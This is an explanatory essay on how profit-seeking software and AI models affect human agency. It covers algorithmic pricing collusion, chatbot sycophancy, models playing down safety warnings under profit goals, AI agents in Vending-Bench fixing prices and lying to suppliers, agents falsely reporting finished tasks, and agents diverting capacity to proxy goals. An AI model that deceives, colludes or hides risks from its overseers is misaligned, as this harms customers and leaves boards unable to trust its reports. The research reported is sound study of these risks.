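Adoption figures don't measure how much say workers have lost, because they count a program that publishes next week's rota the same way as one that listens to staff. *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, from TUAC, the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD, says that 55% of American firms monitor workers' conversations. That is better evidence of pressure on staff than the 90% figure, but it also comes from managers. Workers weren't asked whether they could still choose the order, pace or method of their work, so the survey gives no estimate of the effect on their discretion.

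In a survey by Milanez and her co-authors, 60% of managers said that the tools improved the quality of decisions, but 64% had at least one concern. The most common, at 28%, was that nobody was clearly accountable for what the software decided, and 27% said they could not explain its decisions. A warehouse worker who loses a shift because of a score can appeal to a supervisor, but the appeal does little good if the supervisor neither understands the score nor has authority over it. In that case the supervisor has lost influence too. The survey shows that many managers see this risk, but not how often it happens.

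Profit-seeking alone doesn't determine how far a country's employers automate supervision. Firms presumably buy these tools to save money or manage better, but Japanese companies also want profits, and less than half as many use them. Labour law, management customs, the mix of industries or the price of software could explain the difference.

Some correction has begun, but so far mostly in laws and recommendations rather than in practice. The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close the account of someone who works through an app, such as a courier. Member states have until December 2026 to write it into national law. In its brief on the survey, the OECD recommends consulting workers before introducing the tools and checking whether existing laws are adequate.

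### How pricing software can learn to keep prices high

The role of the profit motive is clearest when a company tells software to maximise profit and lets it set prices. Two shops that agree to keep prices high break competition law almost everywhere. Economists have asked whether two programs could keep prices high without any agreement.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested this in a simulated market. They used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program keeps a table with an estimate of how much profit each price will eventually bring in each situation. The situation is what the sellers charged last time. After each round the program updates one entry in the table:

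new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α sets how fast the program learns and δ sets how much weight it gives future profit. Suppose the old estimate for a price is 100, α is 0.1 and δ is 0.95. The program earns 8 this round, and the highest estimate for any price in the next situation is also 100. The new estimate is 90 + 0.1 × (8 + 95), or 100.3, so the program becomes slightly more likely to repeat that price. If the price had earned the same profit but started a price war, the highest estimate in the next situation would have been lower, and the estimate for this price would have fallen.

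Because of that second term, each program can learn over many rounds that undercutting is unprofitable. The programs are in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, like the leaders in Davidson's argument. Calvano and his co-authors found that the programs consistently settled on prices above the competitive level without communicating. When one cut its price, the other punished it for a limited time, and then both gradually returned to high prices. The researchers got similar results with unequal costs, different numbers of sellers and several kinds of uncertainty.

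Fast reactions make this restraint easier to sustain. Two petrol stations might each earn €1,000 a day when both charge a high price and €600 when both charge a low one. A station that undercuts the other for a whole day earns €1,500. If the rival takes a week to notice, the undercutter gains an extra €3,500 before the price war begins. If the rival's software matches the cut within an hour, the gain is about €20, and then each station earns €400 a day less until prices recover.

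Economists disagree about whether real software will behave this way. In some models, better predictions of demand give firms more reason to undercut each other at busy times. In others, prices rise without any punishment strategy, or the result depends on how the developer designed the learning. A simulated market also can't include everything that happens in a real one.

### Margins at German petrol stations

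Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a public authority in real time. Pricing software that uses machine learning became widely available to them in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) used the price reports to study what happened afterwards to margins, the difference between the pump price and the wholesale price.

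There is no public list of the stations that bought the software, so the researchers inferred it from sudden changes in behaviour. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, explain the method in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They measured how often a station changed its price in a day, how fast it responded to competitors, and how strongly it reacted to the oil price and to local weather. If at least two of these four measures jumped within four weeks, they counted the station as an adopter. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the jumps came in the summer of 2017, which is consistent with the software's release date.

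Better managers might be more likely to buy the software, which would make a simple comparison of adopters with other stations misleading. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as a sign that its headquarters was helping with the costs. Such help makes a station more likely to adopt for reasons unrelated to its own manager or neighbourhood. Using this method, they found that adoption raised margins by roughly 15% on average.

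Margins did not rise significantly at stations with no competitor nearby, so the software was probably not just better at predicting demand. In places with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software, and then by almost 40%. According to the January 2021 draft by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), prices in places with two stations rose by 4 cents a litre, or about €2 on a 50-litre tank, when both had the software, and did not change when only one had it.

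The draft also found that margins began to rise only about a year after both stations adopted the software. That fits the simulations, in which programs need a long time to learn. Once both stations had the software, each became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase. The station with the higher price also undercut the other less often.

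The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain because the study had to infer which stations adopted the software from their behaviour. The draft used three measures of behaviour, counted about 30% of stations as adopters and estimated an average rise of 9%. The estimate for markets where every station adopted changed little between versions, from 38% to almost 40%. If a brand's headquarters made other changes to its pricing policy at the same time, their effects could also be wrongly attributed to the software. To address this, the draft used local broadband quality to predict adoption, which gave similar but somewhat larger estimates. Assad and her co-authors say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by any of the companies.

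For drivers this is mainly a loss of welfare, but it also reduces their agency in one respect. People normally bring prices down by buying from the cheaper seller. If competitors instantly match every price cut, a station gains nothing by being cheaper, and local drivers lose that influence even though they can still shop around. Station owners have also given up some control over prices. The software's developers say that a large majority of their customers let it run without human intervention, so in many towns nobody may have decided that prices should go up. Owners can take back control by switching the software off, but they have no reason to while it earns them money.

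### Why the law has mostly not reached it

Competition authorities look for communication between rivals. Clark and Ershov point out that a station that adopts pricing software on its own breaks no competition law in most countries, even if its rivals do the same and prices rise. They suggest that authorities could test the programs in simulated markets before companies use them. An authority could then check whether a program punishes every price cut by a rival, without having to work out a manager's intentions.

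Courts have stronger grounds to act when rivals feed private information into the same pricing software. Renters in the United States filed more than 20 lawsuits in 2022 and 2023 against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, claiming that it let landlords coordinate. In November 2025 the US Justice Department announced a proposed settlement that would stop the software from using competing landlords' current private data to set rents. The settlement would address coordination through private data, but not the kind in Germany, where the data are public by law.

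Germany's price-reporting rule is a reason to doubt that regulation will fix such problems. The government introduced it because it suspected petrol companies of quietly keeping prices high, and wanted drivers to be able to find the cheapest station on their phones. But the same data also let pricing software track every competitor's prices continuously.

In 2026 the German parliament intervened much more directly, for a different reason. Fuel prices had jumped after the war involving the United States, Israel and Iran began, and the blockade of the Strait of Hormuz raised them further. According to Mondaq's *Fuel Prices And Competition Law*, the government presented a package of measures on 17 March that was in force by 1 April. Stations, which had changed prices 18 times a day on average, may now raise them only once a day, at noon, but may cut them at any time.

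Origo's *Németország intézkedése az embereken csattant* (2026) reports that the average price of E10 petrol rose from about €2.10 a litre to €2.18 shortly after the rule began, and to around €2.25 a week later. Oil markets were in turmoil that month, so the rise is weak evidence of the rule's effect, though the German motoring club ADAC had warned that companies would set the noon price high to cover whatever might happen before the next noon. Polish Express' *Niemcy* cites a price-comparison service's finding that 2,995 of 15,240 stations had broken the rule by 11 May. Station owners blamed slow tills and internet connections.

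A station that cuts its price under the new rule can't raise it again until noon. That could make both undercutting and retaliation more expensive, and nobody has yet shown which effect is larger. The episode shows that if voters are angry enough, a legislature can take only about two weeks to change the conditions under which pricing software works, much faster than the regulators in Stross's examples. Voters were not that angry in the years after 2017, when they were paying an extra two euros for a tank of petrol.

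### What chatbot users approve of

Unlike feeds and prices, a chatbot takes part in people's reasoning. *Who's in Charge?* is the largest study of how often this goes wrong. It covers 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, the consumer chatbot of the AI company Anthropic. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic when it came out in January 2026. The other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

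The study looks for conversations that could lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really theirs, or act in ways that don't fit their values. An AI model graded the conversations, and in a test its grades were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. The most common severe problem was a distorted picture of reality, for example when the chatbot confirmed a user's belief that intelligence agencies were stalking them. Severe cases of this kind appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%), and severe cases of the other two kinds were rarer.

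Some of these conversations showed signs of actual harm. In about one conversation in 2,100, a user appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. In about one in 5,600, a user appeared to have done something out of line with their own values. Some people sent a partner or relative a message the chatbot had written and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true numbers are probably higher, because most people who regret a message don't go back and tell the chatbot.

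These rates are low but vary a lot by subject. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for harm, compared with less than 1% of conversations about software, which made up about 40% of all use. At the December rate, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 severe distortions of reality.

User ratings link these results to profit. Claude's users can give a conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and the researchers graded more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was also above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief, but much lower when they had acted against their values. People seem to notice an action they regret more easily than a mistaken belief. A company that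 trained its chatbot to maximize thumbs up could therefore make it worse for some users while its satisfaction ratings improved.

*Who's in Charge?* then checked whether Anthropic's training pushes in that direction. Developers often train a preference model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then reward the chatbot for answers the model scores highly. The researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into taking over the user's judgment, collected 32 answers to each, and had a standard Anthropic preference model pick the best from increasingly large samples. If the model favoured harmful answers, they should have become more common among its picks as the samples grew, but their share stayed about the same. This kind of training apparently doesn't have to simply follow people's approval, though it didn't remove the problem either.

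Among the conversations that users rated, the share with potential for harm rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. The cause is unclear. The rise came at about the time new Claude models were released, but different people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles. Signs of actual harm fell again towards the end of the period. These findings don't show that profit-seeking caused the increase, and the study has no revenue data.

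It does show that some individuals lost agency, in the sense of making choices well. People who believe a false story about their family still make their own decisions, but they base them on something untrue. The researchers saw each conversation separately, so they couldn't learn whether anyone later recovered.

### Flattery and advertising in ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, and the chatbot started praising users so heavily and agreeing with them so readily that they posted examples online to mock it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, and that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. It also said that users in its early tests had seemed to like the new version.

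OpenAI reversed the change after users complained, much sooner than a court or regulator could have forced it to. Users complained because the flattery was absurd enough to notice, and a milder version might have stayed. Not all users want less flattery. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model that August, many users protested, and the company soon restored it for paying customers. The flattery episode shows how a proxy can mislead a developer, but it is weaker evidence about profit, because a non-profit laboratory that trained on the same ratings could have made the same mistake.

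Advertising would tie a chatbot company's income more closely to how long people use the chatbot. Tangermann reports in *Another OpenAI Researcher Just Quit in Disgust* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called advertisements a "last resort" two years before the company introduced them. OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT in February 2026. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had worked on how OpenAI built and priced its models, resigned the same week and explained why in the *New York Times*.

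Hitzig's essay, which the Indian newspaper DT Next republished as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*, is about the incentives advertising would create. People have told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, partly because they thought it had nothing to sell them. Advertisers could use that record to manipulate them in ways that nobody yet understands well enough to prevent. Hitzig doesn't object to advertising itself, since AI is expensive to run and ads can keep it available to people who can't pay.

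OpenAI has promised to label advertisements clearly, place them below the chatbot's answers and not let them influence those answers. Hitzig expects the first advertisements to follow these rules but worries that later ones won't, because advertising income "creates strong incentives to override its own rules". She points to Facebook, which promised users control of their data and votes on policy changes, then dropped the votes and, according to the US Federal Trade Commission, made private information public. OpenAI's principles rule out maximising engagement solely for advertising revenue, but she cites reports that the company already aims for more daily users, probably by making the model more flattering.

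She suggests three ways to weaken the incentive. Businesses that use AI to do work people once did could pay a surcharge that funds free access for everyone else. A board that includes users' representatives could make binding decisions about which conversations advertisers may draw on. A trust or cooperative could hold users' data with a legal duty to act for them, as the Swiss cooperative MIDATA does with its members' health records.

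Hitzig saw OpenAI from the inside, but her argument is a forecast about incentives, and she gives no evidence that advertising has yet changed ChatGPT's answers. Her comparison with Facebook is a reason to check OpenAI's promises regularly. Users can also switch to Claude, which Anthropic says will never carry advertisements, though Hitzig notes that Claude has only a small fraction of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users.

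### An experiment that could settle it

None of these studies measured both what people wanted beforehand and whether they could still change course afterwards. *Who's in Charge?* calls for randomised trials and for research that follows people across many conversations. The work on TikTok and the Facebook experiments suggest that such trials should assign whole groups, rather than individuals, to each condition, because friends affect one another and writers adapt to what a platform rewards.

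A platform could randomly assign 200 universities to one of two versions of its feed or chatbot for a year. One version would maximise revenue, and the other would follow what users say they want after they have had time to reflect. Students would write down their goals at the start, such as spending less time online or hearing from people they disagree with. Researchers would then compare those goals with what the students did, and each university would hold a binding vote on whether to keep its version, switch to the other or leave the platform together. A similar workplace trial could assign different scheduling software to different sites and record how often staff overruled it and whether their changes stood.

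If students using the revenue version were less satisfied or spent more, that would show a loss of welfare. If they also fell further short of their own goals and became less able to organise a vote or act on its result, profit-driven software would have reduced their agency. If the version that students chose earned less money, the company's decision about which version to offer everyone else would also be evidence.

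## How AI models behave when told to make a profit or trained to win customers

Language models now do work that companies used to give only to people, such as reading accident reports, writing advertisements and haggling with suppliers. A company can tell a model to pursue profit, usually in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every task. It can also train the model on whatever has won customers so far. A manager who dislikes the effects of an instruction can delete it, but training changes the model itself, and a manager can't tell from the sales figures what else about the model has changed.

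Davidson's argument that owners will stay in charge depends on AI warning them truthfully, even when heeding the warning would cost them money. An assistant that keeps bad news from its own company's board would therefore weaken that argument more directly than one that cheats customers.

### What a profit goal does to safety warnings

Eric So's *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) tested whether ordinary business language changes how models handle bad news. Eight models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek, played the financial assistant at a fictional cleaning-products company. In each trial, a model read one document and a list of company policies, then filled in a form to report how serious the problem was and whether the board needed to know.

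Each of the three documents contained a warning sign and a colleague's reassurance. In one, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but the safety coordinator pointed out that the company's threshold for telling the board was five. In another, one shift had several times as many near misses as the others, which the plant's safety manager attributed to a good reporting culture. In the third, a bathroom cleaning product's average eye-irritation score was exactly on a regulatory boundary, but the regulatory manager preferred to use the median, which fell on the milder side.

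Only one paragraph of the instructions varied. A third of the trials left it out. In another third, the paragraph gave the model's main objective as maximising the company's profitability, and defined good judgment as neither reporting routine problems nor missing serious ones. The last third also included the possible consequences of each kind of mistake. With 50 repetitions of every combination, there were 3,600 trials. Three AI models, one of which was also being tested, judged the answers by majority vote. Two people checked 100 of the answers and agreed with the panel about as often as they agreed with each other.

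The share of answers in which models accepted the reassurance and took no action rose by 6.8 percentage points with the simpler profit paragraph and by 5.4 with the more detailed one. The share of trials in which models recommended telling the board fell further, from 74.4% without a profit goal to 60.5% with the simpler paragraph and 66.0% with the detailed one.

The models' written reasoning mentioned the risk in more than 99% of trials, with or without a profit goal, but their financial arguments differed. Without a profit goal, 56% of the reasoning texts argued that reporting the problem made financial sense, for example because a lawsuit would cost more than an investigation, and 24% used money as a reason to drop the matter. With the simpler profit paragraph, these figures were 46% and 36%. Models with a profit goal also rated the same problems as less severe. The rating form didn't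 separate danger to people from danger to the business, so the recommendations to the board are better evidence than the ratings.

With the simpler paragraph, OpenAI's o4-mini and xAI's Grok 3 Mini dismissed warnings more often, by over 15 points, while the rates for Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen hardly changed. In a small follow-up, o4-mini's shift fell from about 20 points to 3 when it reasoned for longer. All eight models date from 2025, and several are cheaper versions of their developers' best systems, so the results may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026.

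### Is it profit, or any business goal?

The paragraph in the main experiment also included a warning against reporting routine problems, which could have caused the shift by itself. In a second study with four of the models, So removed that warning and left only a sentence naming profit as the main aim. Dismissals still rose by 8.3 points.

Other objectives had similar effects. Asking for efficiency and asking for growth each raised dismissals by 9.7 points, and asking for "sound business judgment" raised them by 7.2. An objective labelled "stakeholder aligned" raised them by 6.4 points, as did one that combined profit with safety, though both results fell just short of statistical significance. An objective that mentioned only safety made almost no difference.

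Eric So describes all these objectives except the safety-only one as serving profit, which is a stretch for the stakeholder version. Another explanation is that almost any businesslike goal makes these models more willing to accept a colleague's reassurance. If so, a charity-run hospital might have the same problem as a listed company, and the study would be weaker evidence about markets in particular.

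Another objection is that the models simply obeyed. A company that puts profit first has asked for fewer costly investigations, so it has little reason to complain when models investigate less. *The Profit Alignment Problem* replies that a merely obedient model should also have become more cautious when told to put safety first, and the models did not. This isn't decisive, because a model that already treats safety as part of its job may not change when an instruction mentions it. A better reply is that the main profit instruction also told models not to miss serious risks, and most boards would want to know that accidents were doubling every quarter.

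The effect appears only when the evidence is ambiguous. When a document described an obvious danger, such as an immediate fire hazard, every model reported it whatever its instructions. The trials gave each model only one document, whereas a real assistant might see last month's reports or ask a question. Another test in five industries, including healthcare and telecoms, found a larger average shift of 12 points, but the increase was statistically clear in only two.

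The study had no human comparison group. People under pressure to make money also withhold bad news, so the experiment can't show whether a company would hear less of it after replacing its staff with AI. But an employee who plays down a risk affects one company, while a popular model with the same tendency could affect thousands at once.

### Training on what customers choose

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested the effects of training models rather than instructing them. The title refers to a Scott Alexander essay in which Moloch stands for competition that leaves everyone worse off. El and Zou had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronics from Amazon listings, campaign statements from politicians' biographies, and social media posts from news articles, always with instructions to remain truthful.

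For each product, politician or article, a model wrote two versions of a message. Another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated an audience of 20 people with different life stories, who each gave their thoughts and chose the version they preferred. The simpler training method trained the model to write more like the version that most of the audience chose. A second method, called text feedback, also trained the model to predict the audience's thoughts, so that it could learn which parts of a message worked. El and Zou then compared the trained and original models on new material and had GPT-4o check the messages for false claims and other problems.

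The table gives the results for text feedback. The gain is the number of percentage points by which the trained model's win rate against the original exceeded 50%. The other figures are percentages of messages with the problem, before and after training.

| Task and measure | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Sales: gain in wins | 0.5 | 5.9 |
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.9 → 1.3 | 2.3 → 2.6 |
| Elections: gain in wins | 3.0 | 4.9 |
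| Elections: disinformation | 5.7 → 7.2 | 5.1 → 6.4 |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7 → 29.9 | 23.0 → 25.0 |
| Social media: gain in wins | 7.5 | 2.4 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7 → 4.8 | 7.8 → 5.5 |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6 → 1.9 | 1.0 → 1.4 |

Nine of the ten problem rates rose. Some of the new falsehoods were small. One pitch described a watch case as silicone, which the product description didn't mention, and a post about a bombing reported 80 deaths when the article said at least 78.

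The summary of *Moloch's Bargain* makes the trade-off between success and honesty look neater than it was. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3-point gain raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%. The election figures also combine different models. Some of the relative increases look large because the problem was rare to begin with. Under the simpler method, Qwen's misleading sales pitches increased by 57%, from about 9 in 1,024 to about 15. Its share of wins hardly changed, so the extra falsehoods can't have been a trade-off for more sales. Llama's social media posts became more popular and less false.

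El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories. Populist language and misleading sales claims rose again. On average, election disinformation didn't change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The evidence is therefore strongest for misleading sales claims and populist language, and much weaker for deception in general.

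Real people also preferred the trained model's sales copy, choosing Llama's pitches over the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), close to the result with simulated buyers. But they only read the descriptions. They didn't receive the products, so they couldn't discover, for example, that a watch case wasn't silicone. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might know more than simulated ones and penalise invented details, which could make training on real users' choices less harmful.

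A developer can also refuse to provide such training. OpenAI's service for training its models rejected El and Zou's election task, but they found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media engagement.

### Language models that set prices

Unlike the Q-learning programs that kept prices high in earlier simulations, a language model can start setting prices without a long period of trial and error. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing firms for 300 rounds. They told each copy to maximise its firm's long-run profit and showed it past prices and its own sales and profits. The copies couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate or that the competitor was a machine.

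With the study's usual settings, a firm that charges p while its rival charges r sells this many units:

100 × e^(4(2 − p)) / (e^(4(2 − p)) + e^(4(2 − r)) + 1)

Each unit costs 1 to supply. If both firms charge about 1.47, neither can earn more by changing its price while the other's stays the same, and each earns about 22 per round. If both charge 1.92, each earns nearly 34, and their combined profit is as high as it can be. But if one firm cuts its price to 1.65 while the other stays at 1.92, it earns about 41 and the other earns about 20, so a firm that considered only the current round would cut its price.

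GPT-4 usually priced above the competitive level of 1.47 with both sets of instructions the researchers used. One set repeated that the model shouldn't undermine profitability, and it led to profits close to the most the competing firms could earn together. The other mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, and it led to a lower average price of about 1.69, still well above 1.47. A shop owner could easily choose either wording without realising that it affected how hard the software would compete.

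GPT-4 also wrote notes for its next round, and 239 sentences in them mentioned a price war. Of these, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation and replaced the model's notes with a warning about price wars, and the model then charged substantially more. Worry about retaliation was therefore part of the reason it kept prices up, although most of the notes never mentioned a price war.

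A newer model, GPT-5.2, still did this when the researchers repeated the test in February 2026 with the instructions that had produced the higher prices. The average price was 1.79 and each firm earned about 27, roughly halfway between the competitive result and the joint maximum. These profits were less extreme than GPT-4's, but the new test also used a different memory system, so the improvement may not come from the model. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found similar behaviour when agents chose how much of several goods to sell: they divided the market among themselves.

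In one version of the experiment, the two firms received different instructions. Both still charged more than the competitive price, but the firm whose instructions mentioned undercutting charged less and earned more. Market selection would then favour the more competitive instructions, at least where rivals don't copy them. This counts in favour of markets, because customers gain from lower prices. But two firms that both use the cautious wording earn more than two that both mention undercutting, so they would have a reason to keep the cautious wording.

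Fish and colleagues report that the airlines Delta and Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu use generative AI in pricing, but they offer no evidence that these tools collude. When they asked GPT-4 whether using it would lead a seller to collude, its answer was no. A merchant could rely on that answer in good faith and still overcharge customers. In a speech in May 2026, a US Justice Department official warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

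### Vending machines in a simulated market

Andon Labs, a start-up in San Francisco, gives models more freedom. In its test Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500, runs a simulated vending machine for a year and is scored on the money left at the end. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the work as managing stock, negotiating with suppliers, setting prices and coping with disruptions, and says the main score is averaged over five runs. In a competitive version called Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another.

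According to Futurism, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 finished with just over $8,000 on average and formed a cartel in Arena. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that this model and two successors, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, fixed prices, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Of these tactics, Opus 4.8 used only price-fixing, and less often, but it was also worse at making money.

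The improvement did not last. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5, a Claude model the company tested in June 2026, falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. It also planned to make a rival dependent on it for supplies. When competing against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Fable 5 was the only model to propose fixing prices. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

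In July, Claude Opus 5 set a record of about $11,182 in the single-player test. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) says the model fabricated supplier bids during the test, but describes the test as competitive. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, the competitive Arena round was separate. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol won that round with about $7,400, Opus 5 came second with about $7,000, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 finished with about $3,200. At about the same time, Anthropic said that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Anthropic's claim and the report of fabricated bids could both be right, since a model may behave well in its developer's tests and badly in a business game.

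GPT-5.6 Sol behaved little better in that round. All three models were buying drinks at $1.50. According to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026), Sol persuaded the others not to sell below $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14. The cut betrayed Sol's competitors but gave customers a slightly lower price.

Newer models are therefore not steadily becoming more or less honest. Three months earlier, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had apparently won with clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds, according to a claim by Sam Altman relayed in Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). Altman runs OpenAI, so he has an interest in the comparison. If he is right, a model can win this contest without cheating, and competition doesn't always favour dishonest models. But a single round between a few models can't show whether lying caused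 the result.

The rules also encourage bad behaviour, because only money counts towards the score and a cheated supplier can't sue. The models in the July round knew that their competitors were AI systems. They may have treated the exercise as a game in which bluffing is normal, in which case their behaviour would be a poor guide to how they treat real people.

### What happens outside the simulation

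Anthropic and Andon Labs have also run real shops. Willison's *Project Vend* (2025) quotes the instructions for the first one, which told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to make profits from a vending machine in Anthropic's office. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) reports that the shop's first phase was unprofitable because of mistakes and discounts that customers exploited. The shop did better after the companies introduced a newer model, new instructions, extra tools and additional AI roles, but they made these changes together, so it is unclear how much each one helped. The deployments were also small, with Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) listing seven machines, more than 500 users and a little over $14,000 in total sales.

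In another real-world experiment, *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents email accounts, chat access and control of their own computers, then had twenty researchers spend two weeks using the agents and trying to break them. Some agents obeyed strangers, leaked private information or reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished. Some press accounts cite the experiment as evidence that competition for profit makes AI deceptive, but the agents ran no businesses and competed for no customers. The study is useful here mainly as a warning that agents can make false reports without any profit motive. Testing whether pursuing profit causes deception requires a comparison group of agents with a different goal.

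Real companies also face penalties that the simulations mostly leave out. Customers can return a case that isn't silicone, leave a bad review and buy elsewhere next time. But they can do this only if they discover the problem. Drivers rarely know what a competitive petrol price would be, and nobody outside a factory sees the accident report that its AI assistant kept from the board. Courts can punish some hidden misconduct, but usually years later, and in most countries they can do little about two programs that independently keep prices high. Reputation should therefore limit false advertising more than it limits high prices or ignored safety warnings.

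Deployment could also make the problem worse. Companies can train a model on millions of real purchases, while El and Zou used about a thousand products. A manager who sees profits rise has little reason to find out why. On the other hand, AI agents leave written records of much of what they do, so a board can check how its software reached a decision more easily than it could with an employee.

A company with many factories could test the profit instruction by adding it to the safety assistant at half of them, chosen at random. Inspectors who didn't know which version a factory used would review the same documents as the assistant and record any serious problem it had failed to report. Some factories should use an assistant with a non-commercial goal, to show whether profit matters more than other goals. Others should give the profit instruction to human staff, which would show whether AI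 is worse than the people it replaces.

An online marketplace could randomly give some sellers a model trained to win purchases and others the same model without that training, then compare their advertisements with the goods sold. It would need to follow the sellers for at least a year and subtract refunds, fines and lost repeat business from their profits. If the trained model made more false claims and its sellers still earned more after those costs, competition would spread the practice. Sellers would have a reason to switch back if the costs wiped out the gain.

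Pricing agents would need closer inspection. A competition authority could require companies to keep the instructions they give the agents and the notes the agents write. It could also compare profit margins before and after companies adopt the agents, as economists did with German petrol stations. If agents agreed on a price by email, as they did in the vending simulations, investigators could find the messages. But if agents avoided price wars without an agreement, as GPT-4 did, the only evidence might be their notes and higher margins.

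## What economic models say about prices, ownership and human influence

The agents that kept prices high in simulations pursued their owners' profit at customers' expense. An agent can also lose its owner money by using the firm's computing power for something the owner never asked for. Whether the market corrects this depends on how much profit the agent gives up, who receives the income and how fast different firms grow. Verbal arguments about markets and ownership rarely quantify these factors. Five models published in 2026 are more exact, but they show only what follows from their assumptions.

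### An agent with two goals

In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Gabor Pinter (2026) asks whether prices can restrain an AI agent whose goals differ from its owner's. Pinter works at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, but the views in the paper are his own.

In his model, each firm hands an amount of AI capacity, A, to an agent. The agent puts some of it into useful work and diverts the rest, b, to a task that the owner didn't authorise. For example, a software agent might spend computing power on passing performance tests without delivering the software. The owner knows the agent's goals but can't enforce how it uses the capacity. The agent chooses b to maximise

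m × Π(A − b) + ψ × log(1 + b/b₀)

The first part is the profit, Π, from useful work, multiplied by m, the fraction of profit that people can expect to keep. If there is a 40% chance of a disaster that destroys half of all income, m is 0.8. The second part is the agent's score on its proxy, the unauthorised task. A larger ψ gives the proxy more weight, and b₀ controls how quickly the reward for further diversion declines. The agent stops diverting when one more unit of capacity would be worth the same in either use:

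m × Π′(A − b) = ψ/(b₀ + b)

Here Π′ is the marginal profit, the extra profit from one more unit of useful work.

As an invented example, suppose A is 10, ψ and b₀ are both 1, and useful capacity a earns a profit of 2√a. With no risk of disaster, m is 1 and the agent diverts 1.85 units. The firm earns about 5.7, compared with 6.3 if the agent diverted nothing. If marginal profit were 10% higher at every level of useful work, the agent would give up more by diverting, so the amount diverted, b, would fall to 1.63.

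### How prices restrain the agent

Pinter calls this restraint price discipline. Suppose agents everywhere start to divert more. Firms then have less useful AI work for their staff to build on, so they want to hire fewer people, and wages fall until everyone has a job again. Lower wages make the remaining AI work more profitable, which gives each agent a stronger reason to do it, even if no regulator or owner has noticed the problem.

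Price discipline limits the damage, but output, wages and dividends all still fall. It also requires the agent to care about profit to some extent, since an agent that cared only about its test scores would ignore the price of everything else. Pinter suggests that an agent might care about profit because the firm's revenue pays for its computing.

Price discipline can strengthen owners' control of AI without preserving anyone else's influence. In one of Pinter's examples, AI takes over more tasks while AI capacity stays the same, and labour's share of income falls from 65% to 55%. Output rises by about 5%, but wages fall by about 11%, leaving people who live on wages worse off. AI agents serve their owners better, diverting 6.6% of capacity instead of 11.4%, because useful AI work has become more valuable.

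### When the risk of disaster undermines prices

Diversion can also harm other firms. Pinter's example is the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He assumes that an economy-wide disaster becomes more likely as agents divert more capacity in total.

In the invented example, if the risk of disaster reduces m from 1 to 0.8, the agent diverts 2.44 units instead of 1.85. The extra diversion makes a disaster more likely, which reduces m again. This risk feedback happens because a disaster destroys profit but not the agent's score, since the agent has already passed its test. If a disaster reduced both by the same proportion, the feedback would disappear.

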